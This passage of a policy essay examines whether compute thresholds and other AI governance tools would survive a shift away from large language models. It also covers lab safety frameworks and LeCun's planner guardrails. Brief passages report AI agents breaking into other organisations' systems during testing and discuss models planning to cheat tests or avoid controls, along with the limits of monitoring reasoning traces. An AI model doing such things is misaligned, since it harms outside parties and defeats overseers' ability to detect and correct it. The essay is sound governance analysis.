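*The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, July 2026) described the administration as dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House denied that it approved releases. The known cases involve these two companies' large language models.

In August the administration settled the details of the review with a group of large companies. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) says the review reportedly covers models that are closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and present a national-security risk. A source familiar with the briefing told Nolan that the last two conditions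 had no clear definition. A developer can submit a nearly finished model for up to 30 days before release. The June order allows officials to classify the benchmarking process, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered.

If these accounts are right, Liquid AI's models are probably exempt because anyone can download their weights. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, also report an exemption for open models. World Labs and Inception have commercial products, but their models would be reviewed only if officials considered them both state-of-the-art and a national security risk, which seems unlikely at present. SSI and AMI Labs have no release to review.

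The reported conditions have the advantage of not mentioning compute, revenue or text, unlike the rules in state law. If a closed world model became very good at disrupting power stations, officials could presumably designate it even if it had been cheap to train. But the lab might not know in advance that its model was covered, since the terms are vague and the tests may be secret.

The government can also act against a company that has promised nothing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes the order against Fable 5 as an export-control directive from the Commerce Department, which doesn't depend on whether the company has signed an accord. Officials would still need to know that the model existed and have some reason to worry about it.

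Smaller developers have complained about being left out. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview of the framework. Some of them told Nolan's publication, Fortune, or its sources that customers might prefer closed models that seemed to have government approval. Small companies therefore have a commercial reason to take part, and their absence in this case reflects who was invited more than their attitude to safety.

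### Smaller developers with a framework

Smaller companies also publish safety frameworks. METR's list includes Cohere, a Canadian startup that sells language models to businesses, as well as Naver, G42 and Magic.

Magic's policy is the most useful example for a startup. It puts off full dangerous-capability testing until the company's models pass a coding benchmark, which keeps costs low while the models are weak but commits the company to doing more at a definite point. Liquid AI or Inception could adopt almost the same rule, perhaps with a benchmark for tool use.

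A world-model lab would need a different trigger. It could start full testing when its planner completed a certain share of tasks in unfamiliar buildings without being given pictures of the intermediate steps. It could also start whenever it connected the planner to a language model that can operate software. The lab would need to revise any such trigger regularly, because it might find uses for its model that the original benchmark didn't measure.

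METR has written a draft called "AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI". It calls the draft illustrative only and not a recommendation, but offers to talk to labs that are considering a policy, so a startup with no policy staff could get help with a first version. A good framework for a world model could still be hard to write. Magic, Cohere, Naver and G42 all work on language models, for which other companies had already developed many of the tests.

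### What the labs say about safety

LeCun has been the most outspoken of the founders. Fortune reported on 1 October 2026 that he had "zero concerns" about AI causing human extinction. He considers present language models too limited to be that dangerous, nor is he worried about the systems he wants to build instead.

His argument is that a planner can be safer than a chatbot because its developer gives it an explicit objective and builds in guardrails. A chatbot learns from training which requests to refuse, and a cleverly worded prompt may get around what it has learned. In simplified form, a planner of the kind LeCun proposes would choose the plan *a* that minimises

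C(ŝ) + λG(ŝ)

where ŝ is the outcome the world model predicts for that plan, C measures how far the outcome is from the goal, and G is a penalty for breaking a rule, such as moving a robot arm too close to a person. The number λ sets how much the rule matters. If λ is large enough, the planner will reject any plan that it predicts will break the rule, whatever the user asks for.

This is an advantage for rules that are easy to measure. An engineer can write down a speed limit or a minimum distance, inspect it, and change it without retraining the model. But V-JEPA 2's published planner had only the first part of the formula, the distance from a goal picture, so its trials don't test LeCun's claim about guardrails.

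Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the safety of brain-like AI, has objected that LeCun leaves the central problem unsolved, which is how to write an objective that makes a powerful planner behave well. Nobody knows how to do that for goals much broader than keeping a distance. It is hard to express "don't deceive people" or "don't take more control than you need" as a number calculated from a predicted state. If the objective leaves out something important, a better planner will only pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

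A guardrail can also fail when its rule is right, because the planner applies the rule to predicted outcomes. Suppose 100 of the 800 plans the planner considers are unsafe, and the world model wrongly predicts that 2% of the unsafe ones are safe. On average, two unsafe plans will get past the guardrail, and the planner will choose one of them if it seems the quickest way to the goal. The failures that Maes and colleagues found when they repainted a simulated scene suggest that such errors could be common in unfamiliar places.

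LeCun's case is therefore reasonable for a robot with a narrow job and measurable physical limits. It is much weaker for a general planner with access to computers and money, which is also the kind of system where extinction would be a serious question. Byrnes's objection means that "zero concerns" depends on future research going well, though it doesn't show that the problem is unsolvable or that it is harder for planners than for language models.

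When SSI was founded in 2024, it said it planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure safety stayed ahead. Outsiders can't check whether it is doing so, because the company has not explained how it measures capabilities or safety.

World-model companies are also secretive, as TechCrunch reported on 18 September 2026. A startup has ordinary reasons to keep a new method secret, since competitors with far more money could copy it and early results may be too poor to show investors. But a lab could say which dangerous uses it has considered, who can stop a training run and what would make it call in outside testers, without revealing how its model works.

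### How much a missing signature shows

A company with no product would probably be missing from most of these lists whether it was careful or not. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 95% of careful companies without a product sign nothing, compared with 99% of careless ones. Someone who thought a company equally likely to be careful or careless, and then learned that it hadn't signed, should raise the probability of carelessness from 50% to only 51%:

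0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95) ≈ 0.51

A careful developer that already sells a capable model would be more likely to sign than one that doesn't. If 60% of careful companies selling such models and 95% of careless ones didn't sign, a missing signature would raise the probability that a company is careless from 50% to 61%. A missing signature is therefore slightly stronger evidence of carelessness at Liquid AI or Inception than at AMI Labs or SSI, though it is weak evidence about any of them.

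A company that has signed may even be more dangerous than one that hasn't, because governments have mostly sought promises from the companies with the most capable models, which can do the most harm. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all signed the Seoul commitments before their models broke into other organisations' systems during testing. The break-ins happened because the companies had built agents that were good enough at hacking to get in.

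A signature isn't strong evidence of good practice either. The Future of Life Institute's index, published in July 2026, grades nine companies on 37 indicators. Seven experts assigned the grades using evidence gathered up to 3 June.

| Company | Overall grade | Score out of 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 |
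| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 |

Mistral signed the Seoul commitments but came last in the ranking. xAI signed them and published a framework, but also failed, partly because the reviewers found no procedure linking its capability thresholds to decisions about release. According to the Future of Life Institute, the four highest-ranked companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits.

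The index doesn't grade any of the six alternative-paradigm labs, and some of its indicators would make little sense for them. For example, a company with no product has no system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot) to publish. Other indicators, such as whistleblower policy, legal structure and the plan for controlling a very capable system, would apply to any lab.

A lab can address these matters without an invitation or a finished model, so silence on them would be more informative than a missing signature. SSI has the strongest reason to address them, because it says it aims to build a superintelligence and its employees may be the only people able to warn the public if something goes wrong. It could publish a whistleblowing policy now without revealing any of its research.

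## Whether a new paradigm would undo the means of governing AI

Most of the laws, tests and promises described so far apply to companies that scale up language models. If another method replaced these models, governments might lose much of what they use to oversee AI and have to start again. Several researchers have argued this, and defenders of the present approach have replied to parts of the argument.

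### The case for a reset

A paradigm, in this debate, is a general way of building AI, such as training ever larger transformers on text. The argument has four premises:

1. Governments oversee AI through things that scaled language models need, such as chips and money, or things they display, such as skill at written tasks.
2. A new method might need far less of those resources and display its abilities in other ways.
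3. Governments would then have to develop new ways to find, test and monitor AI systems.
4. They would have little time, because systems built with the new method might become dangerous soon after it started to work.

The first premise is largely true. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains why large pre-training runs suit regulators. Officials can track the resources companies use to see which are scaling up, and can use scaling laws to roughly predict how capable the next model will be. Only large companies can afford the biggest runs, so the burden of regulation falls on those that can best bear it. Caputo wrote when the gains from these runs seemed to be shrinking, and expected other methods to bring more developers into the field. But the premise leaves out negligence law and product rules, which never depended on how anyone trained a model.

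The second premise's claim about abilities is already true of JEPA models, which can't take a written test. Its claim about resources is more doubtful, since world-model labs use ordinary AI chips and AMI Labs raised a billion dollars to pay for its research. Steven Byrnes makes the bolder prediction that a small team could use modest compute to build AI that learns like a brain. The brain shows that efficient learning is physically possible, since it runs on about 20 watts, while a single H100 chip can draw 700. But evolution supplied much of the brain's structure in advance, and nobody knows how well the brain's methods would run on existing chips.

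A large developer could also use a model that the rules already cover to find the new method. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, imagine a company whose AI discovers a much more efficient design, which the company uses to train a second model below the compute threshold. They ask whether the second model should be covered because a covered model designed it, and what should happen if the second model designs a third. The EU's compute total leaves out exploratory research, so the second model's total would presumably start from zero.

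The history of testing language models gives some idea of how long it might take to develop tests for a new kind of model. According to *Training Compute Thresholds*, the first paper on evaluating models for dangerous capabilities appeared around mid-2023. Researchers have since had three years to develop such tests for language models, with great commercial and government interest, and they still disagree about what the results mean. A new kind of model might need a similar effort, although testers could reuse the threat scenarios and some of the statistics.

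On the fourth premise, *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that governments should act early because nobody can tell in advance when they will lose the ability to restrain AI. It classes new paradigms as almost impossible to reverse, because a discovery can't be undone. But it considers a dramatically more efficient paradigm more speculative than ordinary algorithmic progress.

Barnett is mainly concerned with an international agreement to ban training runs above a compute threshold, which would be much stricter than any present law. Such a ban works only if training a dangerous model takes a large, monitored group of chips and if models below the threshold stay harmless. With a very efficient new method, neither condition would hold. The method would affect a law like California's less, since that law mostly requires companies to provide information and was not meant to stop anyone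 from training a model.

### Compute as a proxy for danger

Sara Hooker, in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), questioned whether training compute tracks risk at all and warned that thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Dean Ball, who later co-wrote the paper with Ramakrishnan, objected on economic grounds in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. American law regulates large banks more strictly than small ones, which works tolerably well because banks generally want to grow. But AI companies already want to use less compute because it is a cost, and a threshold gives them another reason to cut back.

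Ball pointed to Sakana AI, which had merged existing open models into a new one that outperformed them on benchmarks. Merging takes very little compute because nobody trains the new model from scratch. It wasn't clear how well the approach would generalise, but it shows how a lab could improve a model without a large training run that anyone could notice.

Defenders of compute thresholds accept much of this. *Training Compute Thresholds*, by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, describes a chain in which more compute goes with lower prediction error, lower error goes with greater capability, and greater capability goes with more risk. Each link is imperfect, so compute is only a crude proxy for risk. Suppose, for illustration, that each link is a correlation of 0.8 and that nothing else connects compute with risk. The correlation between compute and risk is then

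0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

A new paradigm would make compute a less reliable guide to an AI system's capabilities. If half the industry used transformers and half used something a hundred times more efficient, officials could learn little from a compute total unless they also knew which design the developer had used.

Compute would still be a hard measure to game as long as a lab kept to one method. A company can make a model do badly on a benchmark without making it less capable, but cutting the compute used with a given method makes the model worse. This advantage depends on honest accounting, and *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could avoid oversight if the rules let them leave out discarded branches of development. For a lab looking for a new method, those branches could be most of its development work.

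Training compute is even harder to count for models that keep learning. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include all the compute used to run such a model. Suppose the small-language-model lab's 3-billion-parameter model learned from every token it processed. At six operations per parameter, it would use 1.8 × 10^10 operations per token and reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk after about 550 trillion tokens. A popular service could eventually process that many without the model learning anything dangerous. But if the rule excluded this compute, it could fail to cover a model that had changed a great deal since its release.

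### Three replies

#### Thresholds are only a filter

Defenders of compute thresholds say the thresholds should determine only which models are examined more closely. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, proposes that developers test every model above the threshold for dangerous capabilities, and that governments impose restrictions only if the tests find any. The article's prediction that new dangers would appear first in models trained with unprecedented compute has held up fairly well so far, since the models that broke into other organisations in 2026 came from companies that scale heavily.

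The second stage is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, because it can clear them. It does little about dangerous models below the threshold, which never reach it. The reset argument is mostly about those models. Transformer acknowledges the problem and suggests that a rule could also cover models that cost a certain amount to train or have capabilities similar to those above the threshold. It admits that the capability condition is "a bit of a fudge", and that condition would only work if somebody measured the capabilities of models below the threshold.

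*Training Compute Thresholds* predicts that the link between compute and risk will weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust. A legislature that has to pass a new law for every change might still be too slow.

#### A successful method will be scaled up

A lab with a promising method usually wants to train a bigger model, and large companies will copy what works. Either step would bring the method back above the thresholds. Caputo also considers this return to scale.

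The spread of reasoning models is the best recent example. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, DeepSeek published its own version in January 2025, and Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote that July that basically all other frontier companies had copied the approach. The companies with the most compute remained among the leaders. But DeepSeek's quick success supports Caputo's expectation of a more crowded field. OpenAI's small o1-mini also outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics while almost certainly staying below the 10^26 threshold.

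The reply fails if a system becomes dangerous before its developer scales it up. Let D be the compute at which models built with the new method become dangerous, T the legal threshold, and g the factor by which the lab increases its compute each year. If D is below T, the number of years in which the lab has a dangerous model without being covered is

ln(T / D) / ln(g)

Suppose D is 10^24 operations. Training compute for notable models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, according to *Training Compute Thresholds*. At that rate, the lab would take 3.3 years to reach the American threshold of 10^26 and 1.7 years to reach the EU's 10^25. At tenfold growth a year, it would take two years and one year, respectively. If D were above T, there would be no gap. Nobody knows D for a method that doesn't exist yet, so the formula mainly shows how much the gap depends on D.

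Other companies also have to know there is something to copy. OpenAI didn't publish o1's full training method, but competitors could use the product and see that the idea worked. A lab like SSI that releases nothing gives them much less evidence. Employees who change jobs take ideas with them, as Ball noted in Hyperdimensional, so a secret probably wouldn't last for many years, though it might last long enough to matter for governance.

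#### Efficiency helps the companies with the most compute

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argue that a more efficient method benefits large developers as well as small ones. It might let a startup match last year's best model, but a company with a hundred times as much compute could use it to build something better than any existing model. New dangers would therefore tend to appear first at large companies, which the rules cover, and governments would have some warning before small labs caught up. If efficiency improved threefold a year, a lab with a hundredth of the compute would need about four years to catch up.

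This depends on the large company having the method. If a startup keeps it secret, only the startup benefits, and four years' warning could become none. Also, if a certain level of skill is enough to help someone make a pathogen, a small lab's model is dangerous once it reaches that level, however far ahead the leaders are. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that models well behind the frontier could one day pose this kind of risk, and say they don't have a very good answer. They favour heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, partly using more advanced models.

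### What would survive

**Chip monitoring** would work for any method that needed many chips. Under the plan Barnett describes, governments would track new chips from the factories and move all large groups of chips into monitored data centres. Neither the EU nor the United States has such a system. Suppose a system like this left groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip, 16 chips could perform about 2 × 10^23 operations in a year, so they would take roughly 500 years to reach 10^26. A new method would have to be about 500 times as efficient for an unmonitored group of that size to match a 10^26-operation training run in a year.

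Monitors would also need to distinguish training a model from running a finished one. A leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips for training but only a few to run, which makes training much easier to restrict. Barnett notes that future developments could blur this distinction. If a model kept learning while in use, monitors couldn't treat that use as harmless just because the original training had finished.

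**Capability tests** would need new tasks for models that don't use language, although general descriptions of harm could stay. Companies could also manipulate unfamiliar tests more easily, because outsiders wouldn't know what score was normal.

Developers would lose more of what they learn from a model's written reasoning. Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can check these for plans to cheat on a test or avoid a control. The text isn't a completely reliable record of what the model computes, but it is often the easiest evidence to get. Diffusion language models may still write such steps. The Tiny Recursive Model stores its intermediate reasoning as lists of numbers, so a person can read its draft answers but not the reasoning behind them.

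A planner built on a world model leaves a different kind of record. Its software can save every plan it considered, along with each plan's predicted outcome and score. Its goal is also explicit, whereas a developer has to infer a chatbot's. However, the predicted outcomes are encoded in a form people can't read. Researchers can train a second program to translate the encodings, as Klindt and colleagues did when they recovered a joint angle with a linear formula. But they have to know which variable they are looking for, and "is about to deceive someone" is much harder to define than an angle.

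**Incident reporting** could stay almost the same under a new paradigm if the law defined incidents by their consequences. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommends requiring developers to report serious incidents and letting users report them too. Governor Newsom commissioned the report, and Fei-Fei Li, the co-founder of World Labs, co-led it. User reports would be particularly useful for an unfamiliar design, because factory staff might notice a robot behaving strangely before its developer did. The report also advises starting with a narrow list of harms so that officials don't get too many trivial reports. That is sensible for known harms but could delay reports of new ones.

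Many existing duties, including deadlines for reporting incidents, apply only to companies that the law already covers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that many frameworks for frontier AI require incident reports. New York sets a single deadline of 72 hours, while the deadlines in California's law and the EU's code of practice depend on how severe the incident is.

**Whistleblower protection** has a similar weakness. Bommasani and colleagues found that many existing laws protect only employees who report violations of the law. An employee who reports that a lab ignored its own safety policy may have no protection, because ignoring the policy may be legal. Employees of a lab that no AI safety law covers would have even fewer legal violations to report. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that legislators consider protecting good-faith reports of risk, which would work for any technology.

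Small labs also have fewer people who could speak up. Suppose each employee who knew about a danger had an independent 5% chance of reporting it. With 200 such employees, someone almost certainly would, but with ten, the chance would be only about 40%. In practice colleagues influence one another, so their decisions aren't independent, but a report is probably still less likely from a small, loyal team than from a large company.

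**Liability** law lets people sue a careless developer that harms them, whether or not it used a transformer, and *Training Compute Thresholds* says that liability and criminal law should never depend on compute. But a lab can't pay more than it has. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a lab's model causes $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million, but a lab with $1 billion can lose at most $1 billion, so its expected loss is $1 million. It has a financial reason to spend only a tenth as much on prevention as the risk would justify. A lab with less money has even less reason to spend on prevention, and damages come too late for anyone killed in a catastrophe.

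**Rules on use** are just as independent of design, since a law on warehouse robots applies whatever model controls them. Ball and Ramakrishnan object to relying on them because some dangers arise during training or inside the lab, before anyone puts the model to a regulated use, and because broad rules on use can burden more people than rules on models do. Their example is a Texas bill, HB 1709, under which a small business might have had to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm would decide who saw the advertisement.

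### Other ways to decide whom to cover

Bommasani and colleagues group possible thresholds by whether they are based on the developer's properties or on the model's cost, capabilities or impact on society. They recommend choosing a threshold that fits the rule's purpose, then checking when a company could know whether it meets the threshold, how well that can be measured and whether outsiders could verify it. They advise against using compute alone. They also want legislators to leave room to replace the measure itself, because updating the cutoff doesn't help if the rule uses the wrong measure.

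#### Research spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to regulate the company. Their sample wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much this year, on research aimed at AI models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks. The research can use language or any other kind of data, so a world-model lab could be covered, even before it had finished a model.

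A rule about companies can also address problems that no rule about a model would cover. The paper's example is a developer that fails to protect a powerful algorithmic secret, which a foreign government then steals. If the secret is an unusually efficient method, it could be more dangerous than any one model, because the thief could use it without much compute.

However, a lab's wealth is not a reliable sign of how dangerous it is. Bommasani and colleagues caution against general measures of company size because small developers such as DeepSeek can build influential models. At the rental prices used earlier, the training run for DeepSeek-V3 would have cost only $6 million to $8 million. Research spending is a better measure than staff numbers or total revenue because it leaves out a company's other business, but a high threshold could still miss a lab like DeepSeek.

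#### Measured capability

A capability trigger would come closest to what regulators care about. But as Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, it would also give developers a reason not to look for dangers, because their legal duties would begin when they found one. Labs with unfamiliar models could easily avoid looking, since nobody has agreed on how to test them. The law would therefore need some other trigger to determine who has to test.

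Some researchers have suggested adjusting compute for efficiency, a measure called effective compute. If the small-language-model lab's method were 60 times as efficient as a reference method, its 1.8 × 10^23 operations would count as 1.1 × 10^25, just above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends against using effective compute in regulation for now. Calculating it requires comparing the models' performance on the same task, which involves all the difficulties of testing.

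#### Designation by a regulator

Officials could name a model or company individually, as the European Commission can for general-purpose models. That would let them respond to a design nobody had expected, provided they knew about it, but it would also give them a lot of discretion. In August 2026, the advocacy group ARI (2026) criticised the Trump administration for regularly preventing frontier model releases on unspecified criteria, although the White House had denied that it approved releases.

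American courts might limit an agency's power to designate unusual models. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* discusses the end of Chevron deference, under which courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. It also covers the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. A statute would therefore need to say plainly that the agency has this power and on what grounds it could use it.

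#### A threshold that can move down

Better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold, but they also let more small companies build capable models, so a lower threshold would burden more of them. Hyperdimensional describes the opposite choice, to keep raising the threshold to match the biggest models, as equally unattractive because small developers will soon reach the same capabilities below it.

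*Training Compute Thresholds* considers a threshold that moves automatically, for example by staying at a tenth of the compute used for the largest known model. Nobody would need to pass a new law to update it, but it would make the reset problem worse. The threshold would rise as large companies trained bigger models, while a lab with a more efficient method would need less and less compute to train a dangerous model.

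### The burden on harmless startups

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has opposed rules on model development partly because they could burden startups. Ball similarly warned in Hyperdimensional that a fixed compute threshold would eventually put much of the AI industry under government oversight. Transformer defends compute thresholds out of the same concern, arguing that testing every new model directly would be ruinous for many startups.

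The cost depends heavily on what a covered company has to do. Suppose 1,000 companies each train one model above 10^23 FLOP, two of the models are dangerous, and full tests cost $200,000 per model. Testing every model would cost $200 million, or $100 million for each dangerous one. For the small-language-model lab, whose training run cost less than $400,000, the tests could add more than half to the model's cost. Suppose instead that every company files a notice costing $2,000, and officials choose 50 models for full tests. The total would fall to $12 million, but the saving is worthwhile only if the notices help officials identify the two dangerous models.

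*Training Compute Thresholds* makes this a general principle that cruder measures of risk should trigger cheaper and more provisional requirements. Regulators can reasonably require a short notice from a harmless company, but they need better evidence of danger to require an annual audit or a licence. The objection from startups is therefore much stronger against wide triggers with heavy duties than against wide triggers in general.

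Even a light requirement can fail if companies decide for themselves whether it applies to them. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier AI rule in New York that left this decision to companies and produced little visible compliance. An outsider can check a lab's compute and spending more easily than its opinion of whether its model is general.

### The four labs under other triggers

The table applies these alternatives to the four invented labs. The lower spending threshold of $300 million and the rule for models trained mainly on biological sequences are examples. The rule uses the 10^23 figure from President Biden's revoked order.

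| Trigger | Video lab | Small-language-model lab | Undisclosed-method lab | Biology lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 FLOP | No | No | No | No |
| At least 10^24 FLOP | No | No | Yes | Yes, just |
| More than 10^23 FLOP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Over $1 billion of research spending a year | No | No | No, at its average rate | Unlikely, because its aim is narrow |
| Over $300 million of research spending a year | Only if it spends quickly | No | Yes, at its average rate | Unlikely, because its aim is narrow |
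| Dangerous capability found in tests | No agreed test | If tests find one | If testers get access | If tests find one |
| Designation | If officials see a danger | If officials see a danger | If officials learn of the model | If the law allows narrow models |
| Biological data and more than 10^23 FLOP | No | No | No | Yes |

On present evidence, the video lab and the small-language-model lab are probably harmless, so imposing heavy obligations on either would be a mistake. The biology lab deserves a closer look because of its subject, and the undisclosed-method lab because it runs a general agent that nobody outside has seen. A threshold of 10^23 covers all four, along with anyone else who can spend about $200,000 on a training run. A threshold of 10^24 separates the labs correctly, but only because of the numbers in the example, and it would have missed the biology lab if that lab had used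 slightly less compute.

The billion-dollar spending trigger misses even the undisclosed-method lab, which spent $1.5 billion over three years, an average of $500 million a year. The lower figure would cover it whether or not it had customers. The video lab might also be covered if it spent its $1 billion within three years and a regulator decided that planning physical actions was an intellectual task. That would be a false alarm today, but it would burden the lab little if the lab only had to describe its research and say who could stop a training run.

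A $300 million spending trigger and the biological rule would together cover both labs that deserve attention, but not the small-language-model lab. Neither depends on a company's revenue, whether it sells anything, or what kind of network it uses. They would still miss a cheap chemical model like the one that proposed toxic molecules in 2022.

It would also miss the kind of lab Byrnes has in mind. If ten people with $5 million and a new learning method trained a very capable general system with 10^22 FLOP, they would be below every compute and spending threshold in the table, and below the one for biological data even if they trained on nothing else. Officials could designate the system or order tests only if they knew about it, and they would probably learn of it from an employee, a customer or an accident.
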